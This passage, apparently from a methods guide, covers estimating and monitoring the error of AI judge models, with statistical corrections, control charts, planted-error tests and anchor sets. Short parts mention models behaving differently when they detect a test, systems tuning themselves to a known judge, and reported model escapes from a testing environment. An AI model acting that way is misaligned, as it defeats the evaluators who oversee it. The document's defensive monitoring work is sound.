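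Suppose a panel grades 40 solutions. The members all pass 22, all fail 12, and split on six. After exchanging reasons, they agree to pass one of the six and fail three, because in each case someone had overlooked a fact. Whether the other two pass depends on how much repair a proof may need and still count as correct. The panel should report 23 to 25 passes, or 57.5% to 62.5%, and state the two standards that produce those figures. A split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" shouldn't widen this range, because the solution passes either way.

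The range also doesn't cover mistakes that all the members share, or the chance involved in choosing 40 problems. Two systems with overlapping ranges aren't necessarily equal. A rival that scores 24 under the strict standard and 26 under the lenient one is one solution ahead under both, so the evaluator should compare the systems under one standard at a time.

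## Estimating the reference's error and correcting scores

A panel of experts may have time to label only 200 outputs when a judge model has graded 10,000. An evaluator can use the 200 trusted labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, then correct the judge's score on the 10,000. Here, an output is good if the experts would pass it, so any expert mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

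### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models. A judge passes good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad outputs at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. Therefore:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

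Solving for the true pass rate gives the formula:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the judge passes 70% of outputs, the true pass rate is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. In a set of 1,000 outputs, 750 would then be good, and the judge would pass 675 of those and 25 of the 250 bad ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

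The corrected score is only as accurate as the two error rates used to calculate it. If specificity has fallen unnoticed to 0.80, the same 70% score corresponds to a true rate of 0.50 / 0.70, or 71.4%. That drop alone would raise the measured score of a system whose true rate stays at 50% from 50% to 55%. An evaluator who keeps correcting with the old specificity of 0.90 would get 56.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score.

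That happens because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.25 when J is 0.8 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

### Uncertainty from few labels

The judge's 10,000 verdicts make its pass rate look very precise, at 70% with a margin of error of 0.9 points. That range doesn't include the true 75%. The corrected score needs a wider margin because the evaluator has only estimated sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

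[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate over n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs with trusted labels. Suppose the 200 labels cover 150 good outputs and 50 bad ones. The three terms in the brackets are then 0.000021, 0.000113 and 0.000338. Dividing their sum by 0.64 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the corrected score is 75% with a margin of 5.3 points.

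Almost all of that margin comes from the labels. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would shrink it only to 5.2 points. Labeling an even split of 100 good and 100 bad outputs would widen it to 5.9, because most of this system's outputs are good, so the judge's error rate on good outputs matters more.

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 outputs that the experts passed. The margin would be 6.0 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add very little precision. Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats using the expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, however many verdicts it supplies. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval,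 an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the experts drew the 200 outputs at random from the system under test, the share they passed is also an estimate of the score. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels for both purposes.

Suppose the experts pass 160 of the 200 outputs, or 80%, and the judge passes 148, or 74%, so the judge is 6 points too low on this sample. It passes 70% of the other 10,000 outputs, and adding the 6 points gives an estimate of 76%. If the true rate is 75%, the experts' labels alone would have overstated it by 5 points. The judge's verdicts help because its higher pass rate on the sample shows that the sample happened to contain better outputs than the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the correction a rectifier and builds a confidence interval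 that accounts for the correction's uncertainty.

Plain PPI can give a worse estimate than the labels alone when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge. The estimate is the experts' 80% plus the weight times the difference between the judge's scores on the two sets of outputs (70% − 74%). A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves only the experts' 80%.

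In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method and prove that PPI's is smaller than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples. Their formulas give these margins of error for a system with a true pass rate of 75%, using 200 random labels and 10,000 further verdicts.

| Method | Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 | Judge with both at 0.70 |
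|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.3 points | 16.1 points |
| PPI | 4.4 points | 7.4 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

With the weaker judge, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring its verdicts. PPI++ is the safest choice when the labels are a random sample of the system's own outputs.

### Reusing labels from another system

The labeled outputs often come from a different system, such as last year's. Suppose that system was right half the time. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would also pass 50% of its outputs, so the judge's average error on them would be zero. PPI would then leave the judge's 70% pass rate for the new system unchanged, 5 points below the truth. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 75%, because it takes only sensitivity and specificity from the old labels. In simulations by Lee and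 colleagues, it was the only method tested that stayed unbiased when the labeled outputs had a different pass rate from the new ones.

This requires the judge to treat good outputs alike, and bad outputs alike, whichever system wrote them. Judges that favor models related to them don't meet this requirement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can then fail. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results.

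| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores already favored the worse model, and the correction with shared labels more than doubled the error. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). PPI++ identified the better model, but its interval also missed the true difference.

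Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with apparent confidence. The check also needs labels for every system, which uses up much of the saving from sharing.

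### Error rates known only within bounds

An evaluator may know only that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are at least 0.90. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives the range of true scores that are possible in this case. Suppose the judge passes 700 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 300. If it passes at least 90% of good outputs, there can be at most 700 / 0.90, or about 778, good ones. If it rejects at least 90% of bad outputs, there can be at most 333 bad ones, so at least 667 are good. The true pass rate is therefore between 66.7% and 77.8%. With minimums of 0.80, the range widens to between 62.5% and 87.5%. These ranges account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, but not for sampling error from choosing the 1,000 outputs.

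*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on the judge's error rates to get a single estimate. The method jointly estimates the system's failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of good outputs it wrongly rejects. It does this by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. When labels are scarce, maximum likelihood alone can give implausible error rates for the judge, so the method restricts each of those rates to a range.

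The ranges come from the labels. If the judge caught 8 of 10 labeled failures, the method allows a catch rate from about 60% to 88%. If it caught 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. These are 75% intervals, so they are fairly likely to exclude the true rate. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias because the estimate varies less from sample to sample.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately for confident and unconfident verdicts lowered the error by up to about 30%. If most of the error is random, the largest of these reductions are equivalent to having about 220 and 286 labels, respectively, instead of 200. The gains are worth having because the method requires only extra computing time, but they were largest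 when labels were few.

Bounds from outside the data are riskier because more data will not remove the bias from a wrong bound. When failures are rare, the bound on the false rejection rate, the share of good outputs wrongly rejected, matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small error in the false rejection rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate.

### A limit on the labels a judge can save

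*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves the limit mentioned earlier. A judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

The proof assumes that scores are pass or fail, that the labels cover a random sample of the system's outputs, and that the correction is unbiased and doesn't model which questions are hard. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good.

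An example shows why the limit exists. A system is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and each of these three judges gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000.

| Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs passed | Raw score | What 100 labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% | Up to 180 labels |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | Up to 125 labels |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 labels |

The evaluator wants to count the system's 100 failures, but the judge makes 100 mistakes. Working out the effect of those mistakes takes nearly as many labels as counting the failures directly. The second judge's raw score happens to be exactly right, but the evaluator can't know that without labels.

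The limit therefore comes from having to learn the judge's error rates. If an evaluator knew the first judge's rates exactly, a formula from Shen and colleagues implies that 10,000 verdicts would add as much information as about 4,400 trusted labels. Evaluators who take the rates from an earlier system are trying to get this benefit, but they run the risk that Fiedler documents.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues usually found label savings well below the limit. With pass-or-fail verdicts, savings exceeded the limit only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict increased the savings, but a judge grading a stronger model still saved less than half the labels.

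A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each label could be worth up to four. In the earlier example, the judge was wrong on 10% of outputs and the system on 25%, so the limit was five, though PPI++ reached only about 2.3. Such judges are available for weak systems and for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, but they may not exist for open-ended questions to the strongest systems.

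Later work has refined the result without overturning it. Chen, Lu and colleagues confirm that no method of this type can be more precise than PPI++ for pass-or-fail scores. Shen and colleagues' method allows some bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its reported gains are modest. Sampling separately from easy and hard questions also helps, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests the judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half even then.

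### Several graders and no trusted labels

Latent-class methods are meant to estimate every grader's error rates without any trusted labels. They treat the truth about each item as a hidden (latent) class, good or bad, and infer it from how the graders agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed one in 1979 for several graders who judge the same items. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the better graders, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

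The Hui–Walter method needs only two graders, but also two groups of items. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out its three assumptions: the groups have different true rates, each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and the tests' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. For two judges, the share of outputs that both pass is then

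Se₁ × Se₂ × θ + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − θ)

Similar equations hold for the other three combinations of verdicts. The four shares in each group must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Two groups therefore give six independent equations, which is enough to find the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two true pass rates).

The weak point is the assumption that judges err independently, since AI judges share many of their errors. Suppose two judges each grade 1,000 outputs from system A and 1,000 from system B.

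| Verdicts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 682 | 426 |
| Only the first judge passes | 90 | 90 |
| Only the second judge passes | 90 | 90 |
| Both reject | 138 | 394 |

The Hui–Walter model fits these counts exactly. The estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 for both judges, and the estimated true pass rates are 84% for A and 52% for B.

The same counts can arise another way. Suppose A really gets 800 right and B gets 400 right, and a fifth of each system's wrong answers persuade both judges that they are right. B then has 400 good outputs, 120 persuasive bad ones and 480 obviously bad ones. Each judge passes 90% of the first two groups and 10% of the third, which produces exactly the counts in the table. Because the method measures how many answers look right to these judges, it puts B's true pass rate at 52% when it is 40%, and the judges' specificity at 0.90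 when it is 0.74.

No test of how well the model fits can reveal the mistake, because the fit is perfect. Adding more judges won't help if they are fooled by the same answers. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove a more general result. If judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, a panel's verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%, even assuming that good outputs tend to get at least as many passes as bad ones. Narrowing that range requires outside information about the judges.

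Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five diagnostic tests on 500 patients, with four of the tests tending to err on the same people. Statistical models that assumed independent errors gave biased estimates, and their intervals missed the true values too often. Models that allowed for shared errors lost little precision even when there were none, so Keddie and colleagues recommend them by default. But in their simulation, the models correctly treated the fifth test as independent of the other four. An evaluator with five similar judge models has no comparable independent check, though running a program's tests might provide one.

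These methods also give wrong results when they use repeated verdicts from a single judge, because those verdicts are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that a latent-class model that ignores this correlation gives biased and overconfident estimates, and proposes a model with one extra parameter to account for it.

Latent-class methods are more useful when combined with some trusted labels. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which concerns tests for tuberculosis in cattle, suggests starting with a small pilot study that uses the best available reference and feeding its results into a Hui–Walter analysis. In the example with two judges, even a small pilot would expose the problem. Hui–Walter implies that about 99% of the 426 outputs from system B that both judges passed are good, but only 76% are.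 If experts labeled a random 50 of them, they would find about 12 bad outputs on average, whereas Hui–Walter predicts fewer than one.

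## Monitoring a reference over time

The corrections described so far work only while the judge's measured error rates hold. Evaluators can repeat checks on a schedule to see whether the rates have changed, but they need several kinds of check because each one misses something.

| What goes wrong | Check most likely to find it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model, its prompt or its software changes | Regrading an anchor set | A small fresh sample, unless the change is large |
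| New or stronger systems produce outputs that the judge misreads | Blind labels on a fresh sample, and planted errors of the new kind | Regrading an anchor set |
| Facts change and stored answers go out of date | Blind labels based on current facts | An anchor set with the same old answers |
| Systems adapt to the judge or have seen the answer key | Comparison with an independent measure | Agreement among similar judges |
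| Graders copy one another or come to share a model | Variation among graders | The average score |

An answer key doesn't change unless someone edits it, so it doesn't need an anchor set, but it can still have the middle three problems.

### Regrading an anchor set

Suppose a judge regrades 400 anchor outputs every week. This week, 16 verdicts that used to be right are wrong, and 4 that used to be wrong are right, so accuracy has fallen by three percentage points. If the judge hadn't changed, each of the 20 changed verdicts would have been equally likely to switch in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then be 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰, or about 0.012. That is good evidence that the judge has become less accurate.

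The test is sensitive because it uses the same outputs each time. If the evaluator had instead compared two separate random samples of 400, with accuracies of 90% and 87%, the p-value would have been about 0.18.

Measurement laboratories apply the same idea by repeatedly measuring a check standard, a stable object such as a one-kilogram weight. *Measurement Process Characterization*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that these measurements stand in for the repeat measurements of customers' items that the laboratory has no time to make. The check standard should resemble the items the laboratory usually measures, and staff should measure it in the same way. For a judge, this means sending the anchors through the same prompt and software as everything else. An evaluator who pastes them into a chat window instead won't notice a fault in the program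 that reads the verdicts.

The anchors should also be hard to recognize. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A judge is a model too, so mixing the anchors into ordinary batches is safer.

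Evaluators can spoil the test by choosing anchors based on the judge's verdicts. Suppose they keep only outputs that the judge graded correctly at the start, and the judge randomly reverses 2% of its verdicts on every run. The next run will have about eight newly wrong verdicts and no newly right ones, which gives a p-value of 0.008 although nothing has changed. To avoid this, people should choose the anchors and decide their correct answers without looking at the judge's verdicts.

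An anchor set that is too easy can hide a change in the judge. If a new version changes 10% of its verdicts on borderline outputs and none on clear ones, a set with 20 borderline outputs will show about two changes, while a set with 200 will show about 20. Including extra borderline outputs therefore makes sense, as long as nobody mistakes accuracy on the anchors for accuracy on ordinary work.

It also helps to count all the changed verdicts, because accuracy stays the same if 20 become wrong and 20 become right. If two runs of an unchanged judge usually differ on about eight verdicts, 40 changes are more than an evaluator would expect from an unchanged judge.

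Some faults can be detected without trusted answers. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends tracking how often a model's response lacks the structure the software expects. In its experiment, 8 of 48 responses failed this check when the prompt stated the format, and 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it.

### Labeling fresh samples

To see how the judge handles new kinds of output, evaluators need fresh samples, labeled by people who can't see its verdicts. Suppose they label 400 outputs a month, and the judge has been right on about 90%. The standard error of a month's accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If they raise an alarm only when that month's accuracy is more than three standard errors from 90%, they will raise it below 85.5% or above 94.5%.

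An unchanged judge will cross those limits in only about three months out of a thousand. But if its true accuracy falls to 87%, each monthly sample has about a one-in-five chance of falling below the lower limit, so the evaluators would take about five months on average to notice.

Larger samples are more sensitive, but the cost rises quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% between two periods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, evaluators need about 680 labels in each period:

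(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

To detect a fall in the judge's accuracy from 90% to 87.5%, evaluators need about 2,500 labels in each of the two samples they compare. They need fewer new labels if they have a baseline built from many earlier samples. If they already know that the judge's normal accuracy is 90%, about 320 new labels are enough to detect a fall to 85%.

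### Control charts

A control chart plots each new measurement against a baseline and limits set from past data. NIST recommends at least 100 past values for the baseline. If a judge regrades its anchors once a day, collecting that many takes a little over three months. Running the anchors 100 times in one afternoon would capture only short-term variation, and NIST warns that day-to-day variation is often larger.

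The same warning applies to fresh samples, because the standard error of 1.5 points measures only the chance variation from drawing 400 outputs. Suppose changes in the mix of topics also move the judge's accuracy, with a standard deviation of another 1.5 points. The total standard deviation is then 2.1 points, and the limits of 85.5% and 94.5% will produce a false alarm in about 3% of months instead of 0.3%. Once evaluators have enough data, they should therefore set limits from the variation they have seen over time.

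Limits set at two standard deviations give a false alarm on about 5% of measurements. For three standard deviations, NIST gives a figure of about 1%, which is more cautious than the 0.27% implied by a perfect bell curve. Laboratories can draw both sets of limits. NIST's *SOP 17* (2019) describes warning limits that should contain 95% of values and wider control limits that values should rarely cross.

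An ordinary chart tests each measurement separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines them. Each month, the new average might be 20% of the latest figure plus 80% of the previous average. In the long run, this smoothing reduces the standard error to a third (√(0.2/1.8)), or 0.5 points in the example, so the three-standard-error limits narrow to 88.5% and 91.5%.

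If the judge's accuracy falls to 87%, the moving average will be about 89.4% after one month, 88.9% after two, 88.5% after three and 88.2% after four. It will typically cross the limit in the third or fourth month, somewhat sooner than the ordinary chart would. The advantage is greater for smaller falls. If accuracy drops only to 88.5%, the ordinary chart will take almost three years on average to raise an alarm, and the moving average will take less than a year.

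NIST illustrates the difference with measurements of a kilogram check standard that shifted slightly after 1985. On the ordinary chart, only a few points crossed the limits, and the shift was visible only in the plot as a whole. The moving average crossed its limits repeatedly after 1986.

A stable chart doesn't mean the measurements are right. NIST points out that if a laboratory calibrated its equipment wrongly at the start, control procedures guarantee only that its measurements are comparable with one another. Similarly, a judge that has always preferred long answers can stay within its control limits for years.

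### Tests that allow continual looking

The more often evaluators check a chart, the more false alarms they will see. With limits of two standard errors, an unchanged judge has a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 12 monthly samples (1 − 0.95¹²). False alarms also become more likely if engineers rerun an ordinary significance test whenever new labels arrive and stop at the first significant result.

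*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test for deployed prediction models that evaluators can check after every label. The test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%. It also suits a judge if evaluators count each disagreement with a trusted label as an error.

The test uses the baseline labels to calculate an upper bound on the judge's original error rate. As new labels arrive, it recalculates a lower bound on the error rate since monitoring began, using a method that stays valid however often the evaluators check. It gives a warning when the lower bound exceeds the original upper bound plus a tolerance, which is the largest increase the evaluators are willing to ignore. A change in the outputs therefore shouldn't trigger a warning unless it makes the judge much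 less accurate.

A simple version of such a test works like a bet. Suppose a judge's normal error rate is 10% and evaluators will tolerate 12%. They start with $1 of play money. Each wrong verdict multiplies it by 1.667 (0.20/0.12), and each right verdict multiplies it by 0.909 (0.80/0.88). As long as the error rate is 12% or less, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If the error rate rises to 20%, the money will reach $20 after roughly 120 labels.

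Those multipliers are designed to detect a rise to 20%. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the bet tends to lose money and may never raise an alarm, so practical methods adjust the stakes as labels arrive.

A long good record can also hide a recent problem. Suppose the judge's error rate is 10% on its first 2,000 labels and then jumps to 20%. The average since the start won't reach 15% until the evaluators have collected another 2,000 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every point in time and give a warning when any of the tests does. This finds recent changes faster but gives up the guarantee limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so users assess the method by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

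Later methods try to reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces them with estimates of where the monitored model is likely to be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines some labels with another model's predictions. The second approach is safer for monitoring a judge, because a model that estimates errors can be wrong about the same new outputs as the judge, and people need labels to detect this.

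### Planted errors

When a system is usually right, a fresh sample contains few wrong answers, so evaluators can learn little from it about how many of them the judge catches. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 400 has about 20 wrong answers. Suppose the judge used to catch 90% of wrong answers and now catches 70%. It would catch 14 of the 20 instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance, and its overall accuracy would drop by only one point. If the evaluators had planted 100 known wrong answers in each period, the number caught would have fallen from 90 to 70, which is very unlikely to be chance.

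One way to plant errors is to rewrite good answers so that they break the grading criteria but keep their topic and structure. Dev and colleagues automated this and also edited records of AI agents at work, using one model to choose which messages to change and another to rewrite them. Four judges then looked for harmful behavior in 16 edited records. Three judges caught 14 of the planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

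They also edited 16 records so that they met the criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of these correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only 12 correctly, although it had caught 14 of the violations. A judge that readily flags violations will score well if tested only on planted errors, so evaluators should plant good outputs too.

With only 16 records, these figures are rough, and Claude's true catch rate could be from about 44% to 86%. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. Evaluators can keep them relevant by copying mistakes that people find in fresh samples.

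### Comparison with an independent measure

The same answers may fool both the labelers and the judge, so evaluators also need evidence that doesn't come from reading the outputs. Analysts checked LIBOR against other borrowing costs for a similar reason. NIST (2019) lists regular use of a second calibrated instrument as one way for a laboratory to check its results. For an AI system that writes software, the second check might be the number of bugs found after release. For a customer support assistant, it might be the share of customers who don't have to write again within a week.

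The gap between the two measures should be stable, even if they aren't equal. Suppose a judge marks 80% of a support assistant's cases as solved, and 76% of customers don't write again. Over the past year, the gap has averaged four points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the judge's figure then rises to 86% while the customers' figure stays at 76%, the gap is ten points, four standard deviations above its average.

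The judge may have become more lenient, or the assistant may have learned to write answers that the judge rates highly. A harmless change, such as a new product that gives customers more to ask about, could also explain the result. The comparison gives the evaluators a reason to investigate, and a fresh sample can help them find the cause.

Evidence from users can reveal problems that a company's own evaluations miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant worse in March and April 2026. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

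One of the changes was an instruction to keep responses short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks without finding a problem and released it on April 16. The company then ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. For comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, an evaluator would need almost 1,800 results before the change and as many after it.

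Another change introduced a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

A problem that affects only some users can barely change an average. Suppose 5% of sessions have been idle, and the success rate in those sessions falls from 90% to 60%. The overall rate drops by only 1.5 points, which would take about 6,700 labels in each period to detect. Sampling only idle sessions would reduce that to about 30. It therefore makes sense to track the weakest groups of outputs separately, even though nobody can think of every group in advance.

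In the third case, Anthropic's evaluations had shown that a lower default level of reasoning made the assistant slightly less capable but much faster, and the company decided that the speed was worth the loss in capability. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A sequential test with a generous tolerance would have the same limitation, because it doesn't measure how large a loss users will accept.

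These failures were in a product, and Anthropic doesn't report that its graders were wrong. But a team that monitors a judge only with a fixed set of tests could miss a change in the same ways. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations after every change to the assistant's standing instructions, and to release riskier changes gradually.

### When graders agree too much

NIST's chart for an instrument's precision has only an upper limit, because a failing instrument usually gives more scattered readings. Evaluators using a panel of judges should also watch for a fall in variation. Suspiciously similar quotes were one warning sign in LIBOR. The Mistral judge that gave 93% of research proposals the same score would have stood out immediately on a chart of variation.

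Suppose five judges score each output from 1 to 10, and the standard deviation of their scores has averaged 1.2. One month it drops to 0.5. Two suppliers may have started using the same underlying model, or the software may be filling in missing scores with a default. The outputs may also have become easier to judge. Regrading the anchor set helps separate these explanations. If the judges' scores have also become more similar on the anchors, which haven't changed, the cause is in the judges or their software.

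With pass-or-fail verdicts, chance agreement rises as systems improve and graders pass more outputs, so evaluators should track agreement beyond chance instead of raw agreement.

The most persuasive LIBOR screens used a motive to predict where and when odd results would appear, and evaluators can do the same. Suppose developers learn in March which judge a leaderboard uses, and systems released after March score six points higher than earlier ones with that judge but only one point higher in blind votes by people. If the gain is also one point with a second judge that the developers didn't know about, the developers have probably tuned their systems to the first judge. As with LIBOR, the pattern is a reason to investigate, and the developers' training records would be better evidence.

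This use of financial screens is still mostly an idea. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, quotes a participant who said that finance has "refined threat models to find indicators of harm" and that other sectors are still working towards them. Until someone tests these screens on AI graders with known faults, nobody will know how many false alarms they raise.

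### Responding to an alarm

NIST recommends four steps when a check standard gives a reading outside its limits. Staff repeat the measurement, in case the first result was due to chance or a mistake. They discard the affected measurements of customers' items and take new ones. They check recent data for gradual drift. If they can't bring the process back to its earlier state, they set a new baseline and new limits.

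When the reference is a judge, the evaluator first has it regrade the anchors. If the anchor results are normal but accuracy on fresh samples has fallen, the likely causes are new kinds of output or a change in the labelers. If both have fallen, the judge has probably changed, and the evaluator can check the record of model versions and prompts.

Repeating the measurement also lets evaluators use narrower limits. In the earlier example, they could treat any result outside two standard errors (87% to 93%) as a warning and label another 1,000 outputs. They would raise an alarm only if this larger sample was also more than two standard errors off in the same direction. If accuracy really fell to 87%, this procedure would detect it in about 42% of months, compared with about 20% for the three-standard-error rule. An unchanged judge would cause a false alarm in only about one month in 1,000. While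 nothing was wrong, evaluators would need the extra labels in only 5% of months, for an average of about 50 a month.

### What official guidance recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, and to add periodic human review. Evaluators should use the same graders and criteria when comparing systems. They should also keep the logs of both the judge and the system it grades, and record the model version, provider, prompts and settings. Without these records, they may never find the cause of a change in scores.

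The guidance also warns that a provider may serve a degraded model, for example because it has compressed the model to save money or misconfigured it. It recommends checking early results against published scores and investigating large differences. This advice concerns the models under test, but a judge that runs on the same kind of service can degrade in the same way.

The network recommends a power analysis to choose the number of test items, but leaves the schedule for human review to the evaluator. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions. They also report a lack of trusted standards, high costs, difficulty detecting drift and a shortage of reliable answers to check against.

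In January 2026, NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST calls these practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. In August, it asked for comments on a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Costs, leaks and faulty labels

Human labels account for most of the cost. Researchers in the study by Feng and colleagues needed 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison, and at that rate 400 labels take about 49 hours. Regrading 400 anchors with a strong judge costs about 64 cents at the price Li paid. A team can therefore regrade its anchors every day, but may be able to label fresh samples only monthly or quarterly. It can save some of its labeling budget for times when problems are more likely, such as when a new system or a new version of the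 judge arrives.

Anchors can also leak into training data, because the evaluator sends them to the judge's provider on every run. The judge would then reproduce memorized verdicts and look more accurate than it is. The evaluator can protect against this by keeping the settled answers out of anything sent to the provider, and by holding back a second, similar anchor set to use only once or twice a year. If the judge is right on 96% of 400 regular anchors but only 90% of 400 reserve anchors, the difference is more than three standard errors, and the regular set has probably leaked.

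Evaluators also have to keep anchors away from the systems under test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, launched after reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and broken into the Hugging Face platform. A system that can reach the evaluator's files might find the anchors there, so a private set needs strong security.

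The hardest objection is that the trusted labels may be wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of outputs, and carelessness lowers the labelers' accuracy from 95% to 92%. If their mistakes are independent of the judge's, agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts falls from 86% to 83.6%, and the judge appears to have got worse. Mixing items with settled answers into the labelers' work can reveal that the labelers have slipped, as it can with any expert panel.

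Planted errors need checking too. Before Dev and colleagues could use the 16 agent records with planted violations, a human reviewer had to change at least one message in 14 of them. Without that review, the evaluators might have blamed a judge for missing violations that weren't there.

Checking every label again would double the labeling work. As in an audit of an answer key, it can be enough for a second expert to review the outputs on which the judge and the labelers disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, without knowing who gave which verdict.

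## Repairing, replacing or retiring a reference

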